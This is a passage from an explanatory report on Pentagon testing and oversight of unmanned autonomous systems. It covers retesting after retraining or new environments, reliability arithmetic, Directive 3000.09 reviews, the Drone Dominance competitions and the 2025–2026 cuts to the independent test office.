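From these, the tool would estimate the effort in dollars and person-months and the probability of finishing within a given time. In one hypothetical case, users want results in six months, but the estimated chance of finishing by then is only 50%. Before testing begins, the planner can use the estimate to set priorities or negotiate for more time.

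The thesis includes screens for entering the ratings, but not the numbers needed to turn those ratings into a reliable estimate. Deonandan planned to obtain the numbers by regression, which fits a model to data from past projects. Even if each of the 28 inputs needed only one number, the model would require data from at least 28 projects, plus others to check its predictions. Deonandan presents one case and calls the tool "far from complete."

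Over six months, the Army's Operational Test Command tried to test 20 systems together, with 44 stakeholders and more than six sites, but it never finished the test. Deonandan classed 15 of the systems as difficult, mostly because they were new and highly autonomous and did not fit together well.

Planning took about 85% of the hours and running the tests only 2%. The testers spent no time reviewing earlier tests of the individual systems, partly because most had never been tested individually. Deonandan concludes that they should have studied the individual systems more closely and used more simulation, instead of taking immature technology into an operational test. Testing systems separately may not be enough, but without it, testers run into faults during the joint test that they could have found more cheaply in a single vehicle.

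The program manager's team also reported few unexpected behaviors. This is weak evidence that the group behaved well, because the team recorded only 15 tests, while twenty systems form 190 pairs and more than a million larger combinations. Deonandan's account of why the effort failed also relies on ratings from the team that managed it.

Other parts of the project were also unfinished. In June 2011, Ferreira and Tejeda presented a preliminary shared vocabulary for the tool, including terms for test resources, risks and emergent properties, and expected to do more work to validate it. In *Transforming the DoD test and evaluation enterprise to enable unmanned autonomous systems*, Cowart (2011) interviewed stakeholders and used an example to show how such a tool could help them, but testers would need to compare the tool's advice with real test results to know whether to trust it.

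### A fighter and one drone

In 2010, Tenorio, a specialist supporting test planning at White Sands Missile Range, presented an unofficial draft roadmap for testing unmanned autonomous systems. Under the roadmap, testers would work mainly on single systems until 2014, on teams of systems from 2015 to 2019, and on systems collaborating in complex missions from 2020 to 2025.

At the end of that period, some public demonstrations were still much simpler. In October 2025, according to General Atomics, an F-22 fighter pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to control one of the company's MQ-20 Avenger drones in flight. The Avenger stood in for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the drones that the Air Force is developing to fly with its fighters.

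The flight showed that a fighter pilot could direct a drone from the cockpit. With only one drone, it could not show how two drones would resolve conflicting decisions. A single flight also could not establish how often commands would get lost or how many drones a pilot could manage during a fight. If testers counted the flight as one successful trial, the zero-failure rule would support a claim of only 10% reliability at 90% confidence.

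The Air Force may use the software design for these aircraft more widely. Colonel John Cummings of Air Combat Command told Defense Daily in August 2026 that many programs could benefit from this autonomy architecture, and that the planned replacement for the MQ-9 Reaper, a surveillance and strike drone, shares some of the same requirements. A common architecture could spare testers from checking a different interface for every pair of aircraft, but they would still have to check whether the aircraft make compatible decisions. For example, a drone built for air combat and one built to circle slowly for a day could carry out an instruction to stay close to a teammate differently.

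### Who owns the failure

If different program offices had bought the two boats that lost the speedboat, each office could show that its boat met every requirement. Neither would have an obvious reason to pay for a repair, and the commander would still have no boat following the target.

Whether anyone can order a repair depends on how the department manages the group. Ferreira and Tejeda use four types from a 2008 Defense Department guide:

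| Type of group | Who can order a repair |
|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager who controls the members |
| Acknowledged | A group manager, but only with the cooperation of programs that keep their own budgets and goals |
| Collaborative | Nobody alone; the members have to agree |
| Virtual | Nobody, because the group has no central authority |

Problems in managing an acknowledged group may not show until a repair helps one program at another's expense. Engineers could keep both boats from giving way by setting A never to do so. Only A's program would have to change its software, but A would have to stay with every target the two boats followed together, however long the chase. Requiring each boat to get the other's agreement before giving way would share the burden more fairly, but both programs would have to pay for changes.

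There is a good case for giving one manager authority over the interface, money for joint repairs and the power to keep a combination out of service until it works. The main objection is that a manager responsible for 20 systems could delay a useful drone because of a fault in a boat it rarely operates with. Letting the manager prohibit only the particular combination, while each system remained available for other work, would avoid much of this delay.

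Even a manager with that power needs evidence of what went wrong. In the speedboat case, testers would need records from both boats, time-stamped by clocks that agreed to within about a second. If A's clock ran ten seconds slow, its records would make it look as if A turned back before B did, and the people running B's program could blame A for abandoning the target. Each contractor may understand its own boat well but have no access to the other's software. The test plan therefore has to require both contractors to share the relevant records and name the person who will decide which boat to change if the records show that neither broke its rules.

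## Retesting after software and environments change

If engineers repaired one of the two boats that lost the speedboat, testers could no longer assume that their earlier results applied to it. The results might also stop applying if the Navy sent the boat, unrepaired, somewhere new. Testers can look for such problems in follow-on operational tests, but repeating every test after every change would take too long, so they have to decide which earlier results they can still use.

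### Five kinds of change

Suppose engineers write new code for the messages the boat sends to shore. The earlier tests are still good evidence about the hull, the engine and the camera, and also about the steering if the new code can't interfere with it. The code could interfere even if it shares no data with the steering, for example by taking up so much of the computer's time that the boat reacts late to an obstacle. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends code isolation, which means keeping safety-critical and mission-critical software separate from the rest. Testers can then check changes to the noncritical software with smaller tests. The separation costs more at the start, and its full benefits depend on an open, modular design.

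Engineers can list the lines of code they changed, but retraining a classifier may change its answer to any picture. Suppose the old version classifies 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and the new one 920. The new version may have corrected 60 mistakes and made 40 new ones. If most of the 40 are pictures of ferries, the boat has become worse at recognizing ferries despite its higher overall score. The Department of Defense points out in Manual 5000.101 that training a model twice on the same data can also produce two different models. The old tests still support claims about how the boat steers once it has classified a vessel correctly, but not about how often it classifies vessels correctly.

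New hardware can have a similar effect. A new camera changes the pictures that reach the classifier, even if the software stays the same. Testers can still use the engine results, but they need pictures from the new camera to judge the classifier. A new computer can also matter, because engineers may have to compress the model or convert it to another format to run on it.

A new environment can make old test results misleading even when nothing aboard the system has changed. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous vehicle designed for American roads and then needed in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left. Users of crewed systems can often adapt, as aircrews did when they worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. For an autonomous system, testers have to find out whether the software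 still works in the new conditions.

Testers can sometimes estimate a system's success rate in a new environment by recalculating from earlier results. Suppose an unmanned boat succeeds in 99% of encounters in clear air and 80% in fog. If there is fog 5% of the time, it succeeds in about 98% of all encounters. If the Navy moves it to a strait with fog 40% of the time, that falls to about 91%. Testers can work this out without new trials, as long as fog is the only important difference between the two places. They can't do the same for sea ice if the boat has never encountered it.

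A few systems may also keep learning during use, though the department notes that this is not yet widespread. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could also keep it off harmless brown ground. A system that keeps learning can lose nearly all its original training, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. It is especially likely to forget how to handle rare situations, because everyday use gives it no practice in them. Ten boats that learned separately would soon be ten different systems. Earlier tests would support claims about a boat's later behavior only where engineers had set limits that learning could not change. It is simpler to switch off learning at sea, retrain the model ashore and treat the result as a new version.

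Software with a memory can change its behavior without retraining. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that an AI agent that retains information becomes a different test article from one week to the next, even if nobody declares an update. They studied software that helps commanders make decisions, but an unmanned boat that kept a list of vessels it had classified as harmless would have the same problem. After six months, it might ignore vessels it would have inspected on its first day.

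### Ten trials a week

To show a 99% success rate with 90% confidence, testers need 230 trials of the boat without a failure. At ten live trials a week, this takes 23 weeks. If engineers replace the software every 13 weeks, testers can complete only 130 of the 230 trials on each version before it is replaced.

| Time between versions | Trials of each version | Success rate supported at 90% confidence, with no failures |
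|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 79.4% |
| 4 weeks | 40 | 94.4% |
| 13 weeks | 130 | 98.2% |
| 26 weeks | 230, after 23 weeks | 99.0% |

The shortfall at 13 weeks matters because a boat that succeeds 98.2% of the time fails nearly twice as often as one that succeeds 99% of the time.

Testers would have to work much faster to solve the problem. At 18 trials a week they could finish in just under 13 weeks, but by then the next version would be ready. To finish in three weeks and leave ten weeks for service, they would need to run 77 trials a week. The Navy could instead wait to use each version until testers had finished. Its boats would then run software that was at least 23 weeks old, which might have faults that engineers had already corrected.

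Some militaries may want updates far more often than every 13 weeks. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which militaries buy hardware over decades but need to change software and AI models within days or hours. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues work for fortiss, a German research institute that offers itself as a technical partner for this kind of engineering. The wartime experience they cite from Ukraine is less extreme, with software changes that can influence battlefield outcomes over months. But even an update every few months would leave too little time for 230 live trials, which take 23 weeks at ten a week.

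### Ways to save trials

In regression testing, testers rerun old tests on new software to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The Department of Defense tells them to automate this as far as possible. Suppose the boat's testers have a library of 3,000 simulated encounters that a group of computers can repeat overnight. If an update makes the boat fail in one encounter in 1,000, the library has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. This assumes that the library resembles what the boat will meet in service, and that the update has not introduced behavior the old tests never exercised, such as a new way of passing a vessel at night.

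Testers can also reuse earlier live trials. Suppose the previous version completed 230 trials without a failure, and testers count each as half a trial of the new one. If they use the same Bayesian method as for developmental results, the new version needs 114 failure-free trials. These take more than 11 weeks, leaving less than two weeks before the next update. If the value of each result halves again at every update, the saving doesn't grow, and every later version still needs about 115 new trials.

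The right weight for earlier trials depends on what has changed. Testers might reasonably count almost all of them in full if engineers have only changed the color of a button on the supervisor's screen. But if engineers have replaced the classifier, testers might not be able to count any of the trials that depended on it.

Simulation can help testers decide which live trials to run. For example, they could run the old and new versions of the software through the same 10,000 simulated encounters and find that the two versions decide differently in 200 of them. Live trials of encounters like those 200 would be a good way to look for new faults, but not to estimate the success rate.

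Simulation can reduce the number of live trials only if the simulator reproduces the difference between the versions. If the new classifier has trouble with glare and the simulator has no glare, the two versions will look identical. The simulator may also be accredited only for the old camera. Testers might have to recheck the simulator using some of the live trials they had hoped to avoid.

### The retesting rules for autonomous weapons

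The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, has specific rules for retesting. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would cover the example boat only if the Navy armed it. However, the Department of Defense recommends in its guidebook that testers apply the same principles to every autonomous system. The main rules for changes after the initial operational test are:

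- Testers check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. They use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible.
- They identify any new operating states. An operating state is a mode of behavior, such as patrolling or following.
- If the Director requires it, they run additional tests to find out how the system behaves in each new or revised state.
- If the ways in which the system moves between states have changed, the Director may require a follow-on operational test of the whole system.
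- The service that owns the weapon arranges monitoring, to identify changes in the design or the operating environment that call for more testing.

A weapon whose algorithms or intended uses change substantially may also need new approval from senior officials.

The directive also calls for tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data, though every change may create more work for testers.

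The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the previous edition, had stricter rules on new states. It required a regression test of the software after any change, and further testing of every new or revised state. In the 2023 edition, the department asks for "best-available" methods and lets the Director decide which states need more tests. This flexibility is sensible for minor changes, but it makes the result depend more on the Director's judgment and staff. The 2023 edition also added the monitoring rule, which can catch problems that begin without any change to the software.

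Global Hawk is a partial example of retesting an unmanned system already in service. The upgrade test that the Air Force halted in 2011 shows why upgrades need retesting under realistic conditions. But the aircraft followed preset plans, so its history is of little use for predicting how testers would handle a retrained model.

### A boat with four operating states

A state-transition matrix is a table of a system's operating states and the events that move it from one to another. In this simple version for the example boat, each row is the boat's current state and each column is a state it could enter next:

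| Current state | Patrol | Inspect | Follow | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | – | Detects a vessel | Never | Low fuel or lost link |
| Inspect | Vessel is harmless | – | Vessel is suspicious | Low fuel or lost link |
| Follow | Vessel leaves the area | Never | – | Low fuel or lost link |
| Return | Never | Never | Never | – |

Four states allow 12 possible moves from one to another. The boat's software permits seven and forbids five.

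Suppose engineers add a fifth state, in which the boat shelters from storms. Testers have to find out how the boat behaves while sheltering and consider eight more moves between states, four into the new state and four out of it. For example, they would need to know whether the boat can safely stop following a vessel in a crowded channel when a storm arrives.

Changing a single cell can cause a problem that is harder to find. In the original design, a boat that starts to return keeps going until it reaches port. Suppose engineers decide this wastes too many patrols, and let the boat resume its patrol whenever the radio link recovers. The link fails, the boat turns for home, and its fuel runs low on the way. When the link recovers, the boat switches to patrol, then immediately back to return because its fuel is low, then to patrol again because the link is still working. It may keep switching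 until it runs out of fuel.

The boat patrols and returns as designed, so testers would miss the fault if they tested each state separately. They would also miss it if they tested low fuel and a lost link on different days. A change to the matrix may therefore justify a follow-on test of the whole system.

The matrix is much less useful for detecting the effects of retraining. The classifier labels vessels as suspicious or not, and a retrained one may label hundreds of them differently without changing any cell in the matrix. Testers who looked only at the matrix would conclude that the boat was the same as before. For a retrained model, they have to rely on the safety checks, new tests of the classifier and monitoring.

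### Drift and earlier versions

Manual 5000.101 also covers unarmed autonomous systems, so its rules would apply to the example boat. The manual requires program managers to set criteria that trigger new operational or live fire testing after fielding. A program's test strategy must list the measures testers will re-evaluate as the system gets new sensors and data and as threats change. It must also include a plan for monitoring changes in the design and the environment.

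The department leaves the criteria for retesting to program managers. The boat's manager might require new tests after any retraining, change of camera or move to a new region. But new tests take time and money, which gives the manager a reason to set loose criteria. For example, if the criterion were "a major change to the classifier", people could disagree about which changes are major.

The department also requires test plans to state when and how often developers train each model, and whether they do so during tests. Testers must track the versions of the model and its data, or they could attribute a good result to the wrong version.

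Testers must also make it possible to detect data drift, a change over time in the data that a model receives. Suppose the boat classified 12% of vessels as ferries during its tests, but 20% of the 200 vessels it met last month. Chance would typically move the monthly share by about 2.3 percentage points, so something has probably changed. A company may have opened a new ferry route, or salt on the lens may be making fishing boats look like ferries. The boat's records are enough to reveal the drift, but someone has to look at the pictures to find the cause.

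It is harder to tell whether performance has fallen. Suppose the manager orders new tests whenever the boat fails at least three times in 100 encounters. If its true success rate is still 99%, it has about an 8% chance of triggering the tests. If the rate has fallen to 97%, it has about a 42% chance of not triggering them. The manager could reduce both errors by using more encounters, but the boat would then spend longer in service before anyone noticed the problem.

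If a new version performs badly, operators may want to return to an earlier one. The department tells testers to support this option, along with automatic alerts, safer modes and ways to disengage the system. The earlier version is attractive because it has already been tested, but the results describe the boat and its surroundings as they were then. If the Navy has since replaced the camera, the old classifier may work poorly with the new pictures. The old version may also do no better against an enemy's new disguise, if that is causing the trouble. Testers therefore need to try the earlier version on the current boat before anyone relies on it as a backup.

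Richard and colleagues also suggest that when testers can't produce all the evidence they need, officials should set conditions under which the existing evidence expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the boat, the classifier results might expire after a year, or as soon as ferries made up more than 20% of the vessels it met. They base this suggestion on a review of 240 documented test practices and on interviews with experts. The idea is reasonable, but a review of existing practices can't show how often such conditions would catch a real failure in time.

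### Certifying one task at a time

A program can also limit what a system may do while testers gather evidence. The Department of Defense describes task-based certification, in which testers judge whether the system can perform specific mission tasks and officials permit only those it has passed. The department compares this to how people gain qualifications during training. The example boat might start with daylight patrols, then add night patrols, and later follow other vessels. The Navy could begin using the boat before testers had evaluated every task, and could withhold permission for any task where the evidence was weak.

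The department acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time to develop and that judging complex decisions can be subjective. Another weakness is that when several tasks depend on the same component, retraining it for one task can make it worse at another, whereas a driver who learns to handle a truck does not usually forget how to drive a car. For example, if engineers retrain the boat's only classifier to follow speedboats, the boat may become worse at recognizing ferries on an ordinary patrol, a task it already has permission to perform.

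Suppose the boat will have five tasks, and engineers must retrain a classifier that all the tasks use whenever they add one. Testers check one task the first time, two the next time, and so on up to five, which makes 15 checks instead of five. If each check takes 230 separate trials, testers must run 3,450 trials instead of 1,150. At ten trials a week, that takes more than six and a half years instead of just over two.

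Engineers can avoid some of this by giving the new task its own classifier and leaving the old one alone. The boat then needs more computing power, and its two classifiers may disagree about the same vessel. Testers can also keep a list of the components each task uses, so officials know which permissions to suspend after a change. Officials might suspend night patrols for a few weeks after a new searchlight is installed, but after a classifier is retrained they could keep the boat in harbor until testers had checked every task that depends on it.

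## Which unmanned systems face the full sequence, and who checks

Unless someone is responsible for requiring tests, officials won't keep a boat in harbor until it has been tested. Who has that responsibility depends on the program's cost, its acquisition pathway and whether the Director has put it on the oversight list. Senior officials may also have to approve a weapon that selects its own targets, whatever it costs.

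### Four pathways to the fleet

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 applies the department's rules on operational and live fire testing to all six acquisition pathways, so a program can't avoid the rules by choosing a faster pathway. The choice of pathway affects which tests come before fielding and which can wait. Four pathways matter most for unmanned systems, while the other two cover business software and contracted services.

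| Pathway | Operational and live fire tests | Who makes the decision | Fielding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Operational assessments, the initial operational test, and live fire testing where it applies | The department's acquisition chief or a service acquisition executive | Full-rate production |
| Middle tier, for rapid prototyping or rapid fielding | Tests tailored to the program's goals | The program's decision authority, usually in the service | An "outcome determination," which may include a decision to start production |
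| Urgent, for needs the department can meet in under two years | Tests to support deployment, then an assessment after deployment with any remaining live fire testing | The program's decision authority | Production and deployment, with a later decision on what to do with the equipment |
| Software | An operational assessment or an initial operational test, depending on how critical the release is | The program's decision authority | Each release, at least once a year |

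Suppose the Navy wants 100 of the example boats. On the major capability pathway, ordinary sailors test the boat before the Navy commits to full-rate production. On the urgent pathway, the first boats could be on patrol within two years, and testers would finish assessing them during those patrols. That assessment could be more realistic than any test on a range, because the traffic and weather are real. But if testers find that the boats pass too close to tankers at night, the boats may already have been doing so for months.

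A middle tier program has less time to plan tests once it is underway, so the department wants the program's test strategy and plans ready before it enters the pathway. The Navy could use the middle tier to build a prototype boat, then move to the major capability pathway for production and run the full test sequence there. It could also put the boats straight into service, in which case the tailored tests might be the only ones they ever undergo.

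GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Defense Department had increased its use of the middle tier, where programs should take no more than five years.

With the software pathway, the risk is that no one tests new releases on the boat. If the Navy used the pathway only for the boat's decision-making software, testers could watch the developers' automated tests and judge every release, but each release would still need testing on the boat. If the hull and software programs had separate test plans, each could leave that testing to the other.

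### What changes when the Director is watching

The oversight list determines who outside the service sees the test plans. Major programs go on it because of their size. The Director can add others that attract a lot of interest from Congress or the department, provide a critical capability, or might grow to that size. To help the Director choose, the services submit their acquisition strategies and early test concepts.

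A program that is not on the list still has to follow Instruction 5000.98, but the service approves its own test plans and the Director does not give Congress a separate assessment.

Oversight of middle tier programs depends heavily on the Director's discretion. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) groups them with programs outside the major category and asks whether Congress should explicitly require the Director to oversee them. Congress gave the Director's office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. By February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110 such programs, according to Military Times. The services may have tested the rest thoroughly, but the Director was not required to check.

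### Two reviews for weapons that choose targets

Directive 3000.09 adds two senior reviews for some weapons, depending on what they do. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

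Many weapons with some autonomy do not need either review. The January 2023 edition exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only equipment as targets and not people;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend deployed unmanned vehicles, again only against equipment;
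- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

If the Navy armed the example boat with a gun that shot down incoming drones under a sailor's supervision, the boat would probably qualify for an exemption. If the boat's software could instead choose which vessels to attack, it would need both reviews.

The reviews assess plans and evidence but produce no test data. Before development, when there is no finished weapon to test, the officials consider the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. They also ask whether commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Before fielding, they look at the test results, the training and a final legal review. A drone could hit 99% of its targets in tests and still fail the review if commanders couldn't reliably limit where it searched.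 An operational test can measure how often the drone strays outside its area, but someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews, except the legal review, for an urgent military need. A waiver would not cancel the testing requirements in Instruction 5000.98. Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report regularly on lethal autonomous weapons that have received approval or a waiver. These reports go to congressional committees, so the department could grant a waiver without the public learning of it.

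A cheap drone can therefore need more senior approval than an expensive missile. But officials have to know what the drone's software can do, and an update can change that. An update that lets a semi-autonomous drone pick its own targets makes the drone an autonomous weapon, even if its airframe and price stay the same.

### The Gauntlet competitions

The Drone Dominance Program buys small drones, mainly one-way attack drones, through a series of competitions called Gauntlets. The department wants more than 200,000 drones from the program by 2027. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, runs the program. Harper reported the results of the second competition in September 2026.

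| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fort Benning, Georgia | Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Range result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 platforms tested at long distance reached 15 km |
| Purchases | About 30,000 ordered | About 60,000 planned |

In Gauntlet 2, 19 companies entered 23 drone designs, 11 in "deep strike" and 12 in "close quarters battle." Military operators flew 1,858 sorties, an average of about 81 per design. By comparison, the Air Force completed 18 missions in Global Hawk's initial operational test. If one design flew 81 sorties without a failure, the zero-failure rule would support a claim of about 97% reliability at 90% confidence.

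The program ranked the entrants in each mission area, with Perennial Autonomy first in deep strike and Neros first in close quarters battle. The department plans to buy from the top five in each area, which makes nine companies because Neros placed in both. The rankings only compare the drones with each other, so a drone could rank first and still perform poorly.

Officials pointed to the range results as a sign of progress. The drones probably improved, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 11 drones in the second competition were entered in a long-range event, while the 24% figure from the first may include drones designed for short distances.

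| Question for an operational test | What Gauntlet 2 can answer |
|---|---|
| Can military users fly it? | Military operators flew all the sorties, though less experienced units might do worse |
| Can it reach the target? | All 11 long-distance designs reached 15 km, which is not the same as reaching it every time |
| How often does it destroy the target? | The sortie counts and ranges do not give a hit rate |
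| Can units store it and keep it working? | A few weeks of flying cannot show what happens after a year in a container |
| Will the delivered drones match the ones in the competition? | Only tests of production drones can show this |

Testers could close the last gap using only 2,070 drones, or about 3.5% of the planned purchase. They would take 230 production drones from each of the nine companies and fly each one the required distance. If none of a company's drones failed, the testers could claim 99% reliability for that company's drones at 90% confidence.

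A competition also changes the incentives that led Congress to want independent testers. A manager with 19 companies to choose from can drop one and keep the program on schedule, which makes the program office more credible when it compares drones. The competition does less for its credibility in judging whether any of the drones will work against a capable enemy, because finding that none would could threaten the whole program.

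The results give little information about how autonomous the drones were. Human operators flew them, but an operator can steer a drone all the way to its target or mark the target and let software finish the attack. The published rankings and sortie totals do not separate these two methods. They also do not show that any drone selected its own targets, so they are not enough to determine whether the senior reviews applied. If the drones used software for part of the attack, officials would need results for that mode, because a high score under manual control is little evidence of how well the software performs.

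### How a large purchase can stay below the threshold

The procurement threshold for a major program is $3.065 billion in 2020 dollars. A purchase of 200,000 drones would stay below it if they cost less than about $15,300 each on average, though high research spending could still make the program major.

The department's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for what Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the Drone Dominance initiative. That would be $268,000 for each of 200,000 small drones, so the request presumably covers far more than the Gauntlets. If officials treated all of it as one program, it would exceed the threshold many times over, but if they divide it among dozens of smaller purchases, each may fall below.

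Dividing unmanned systems into separate programs makes sense because a reconnaissance boat and a one-way attack drone have different users and missions, and a single test plan for both would be useless. But many small programs could use the same radio or autonomy software, with none of them large enough for the Director to oversee automatically. A fault in that software could affect more systems than a fault in one major program.

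### One office for unmanned systems

Since July 2026 one office has managed many of these smaller programs. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of this portfolio office for unmanned systems. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the office took in the Defense Innovation Unit and two other organizations. It manages unmanned boats and underwater vessels, counter-drone equipment and the smaller classes of drone, but not major programs or the Navy's current medium-sized unmanned ships. The size rule will therefore not put any of its programs on the Director's list.

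The department says the office delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned surface and underwater vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to U.S. Central Command in 2026, as part of a $782 million effort. These figures do not show how well the equipment works or what testing preceded delivery.

The manufacturers or the services may have tested the equipment even though no test report is public. Some results may be classified, and on the urgent pathway part of the assessment comes after deployment. To judge the testing, an outsider would need to know which pathway each system took, what its test strategy required and who approved it.

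The department's main reason for working this way is speed. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin work by October 2027. He promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and let troops and engineers adapt together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He said Ukraine had shown that a system built to adapt was needed more than any one type of drone.

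This argument has merit because troops who choose their own drones have to live with the results, so they have less reason than a distant program office to accept a bad drone. They can also report a fault within days. But they can't easily see rare failures. If a drone flies toward friendly troops once in 500 launches, a unit that launches 50 has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Someone has to collect the results from many units and look for such failures.

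A few people hold several of the jobs involved. Owen West, for example, directs the Defense Innovation Unit, heads the unmanned systems office and co-leads the project preparing the new command. Having one person in charge can prevent disputes between programs that leave no one responsible for a fault. But it also gives West a stake in the competitions, the purchases and the command that will use the equipment, which leaves independent testers with more to do.

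### The cuts to the Director's office

The Director's office has had fewer staff since 2025. On May 27 of that year, Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that he presented the order as a way to save $300 million a year.

In an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross put the reductions at about 74% of the staff and almost 80% of the budget. Citing GAO, they write that authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30. GAO's breakdown by area gives a smaller starting figure and also shows a partial recovery:

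| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The breakdown probably leaves out some positions that the figure of 126 includes. On either count, the office lost at least about two-thirds of its civilian positions within weeks, then regained 15 by January.

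The oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173, a smaller proportional drop than the cut in positions. The totals in the table work out to about three programs per position before the order, almost six just after it and about four in January 2026. This is a rough measure, because not everyone in the office oversees programs and some programs need far more attention than others. It fits what staff told GAO, that they had received more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well.

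One of those fields was electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That gap is serious because whole fleets of drones may share a receiver. An office with no jamming expert could approve a plan that tests the drones only against weak jamming.

The order also ended the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* quotes IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, telling staff that the notice meant "terminating all IDA tasks" for the Director. IDA managed the office's central store of raw test data, and the Director's staff told GAO that they lost access to it for about two months. Without past data, testers can't combine old and new results to reduce the number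 of trials, or check a service's claim that an update has not changed much.

It is less clear how much the cuts shortened the list, because the department had canceled or merged some of the programs. The counts also differ. In an earlier letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited 251 programs before the change and 94 removals, which would leave 157. The Director may have added some programs later, or the two lists may use different counting methods. In August 2026, Warren and Norcross were still asking Hegseth how the department had chosen which programs to drop.

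### Whether a second set of testers is redundant

Each service already has a test agency outside its program offices, so the department has a reasonable argument that some of the Director's work is duplication. Two teams may attend the same test, analyze the same data, and ask the program for the same documents. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

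Critics reply that the test agencies answer to the services that want the weapons. The Predator and Global Hawk cases support them, because the Air Force's testers judged both aircraft more favorably than the Director did. Without the Director's separate analysis, Congress would have had a rosier picture. Two cases can't show how often this happens, though, and the services kept using both aircraft anyway.

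Hegseth's November 2025 acquisition memorandum and the accompanying strategy go further in the same direction. According to DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, the strategy directs the department to "prioritize integrated testing to optimize test resources, avoid redundancies," and use data to track programs and their performance. DOT&E called this both a challenge and an opportunity, and said it was working with the services to carry it out.

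Integrated testing was already department policy, but someone has to decide whether a voyage by the example boat with engineers aboard was realistic enough to count as operational testing. The program office would like it to count, because otherwise the boat has to make another voyage. Sharing more tests between developmental and operational testing requires more of these decisions, and fewer independent people are now available to make them.

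### The reports that left the public website

On July 30, 2026, the Director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to readers with a Common Access Card, a military identity card. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the department said it did this because foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

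The argument is reasonable for new reports. One report might show that a drone loses its radio link in heavy rain, and another that a class of boats carries the same radio. Neither fact alone may be worth classifying, but an enemy who knew both could work out when to attack. The argument is much weaker for old reports, since anyone who wanted them has had years to copy them. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the department's website on August 17, although the links to them were gone. It then published its own links.

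Warren and Norcross objected to the removal in their August 12 letter. The dispute is over who may read the reports they want back. Defense Daily described their complaint as one about classification, but those reports are unclassified, and the department has not said that it reclassified them. The lawmakers point out that if the annual report is classified or restricted, the law requires the Director to send Congress a version that anyone may read.

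The requirement that the lawmakers quote concerns what the Director sends to Congress, and taking a report off a website does not stop the Director from sending it. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that the department is also legally required to publish the reports online. If so, removing them from public view is a problem even if every committee still gets its copy.

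Losing the public reports also makes it harder to check the department's claims about unmanned systems. Much of what outsiders know about Global Hawk's testing comes from the Director's published work. In its own account, the Air Force acknowledged that the aircraft had limitations but did not say how far its coverage fell short.

The letter contained 26 questions for Hegseth, including what analysis the cuts were based on and how the office would oversee programs in fields where it had lost its experts. The deadline for answers was August 26. Five days after that deadline, Defense News reported that lawmakers were still demanding answers.

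### What Congress has required so far

Congress responded to the staff cuts before the reports disappeared. Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, including contracts with research centers. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's audit shows the department is not meeting this requirement, but the law does not define how much is enough. The Director has wide discretion over programs that are not major, and a smaller budget may look sufficient if the Director oversees fewer programs.

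GAO suggested that Congress consider an explicit rule for middle tier programs, which would reduce that discretion. Congress could base the rule on the number of systems or on whether they make their own decisions, not only on cost. Covering every small drone would overwhelm an office of 45 people, but covering shared autonomy software might add only a few programs to the list while reaching thousands of vehicles.

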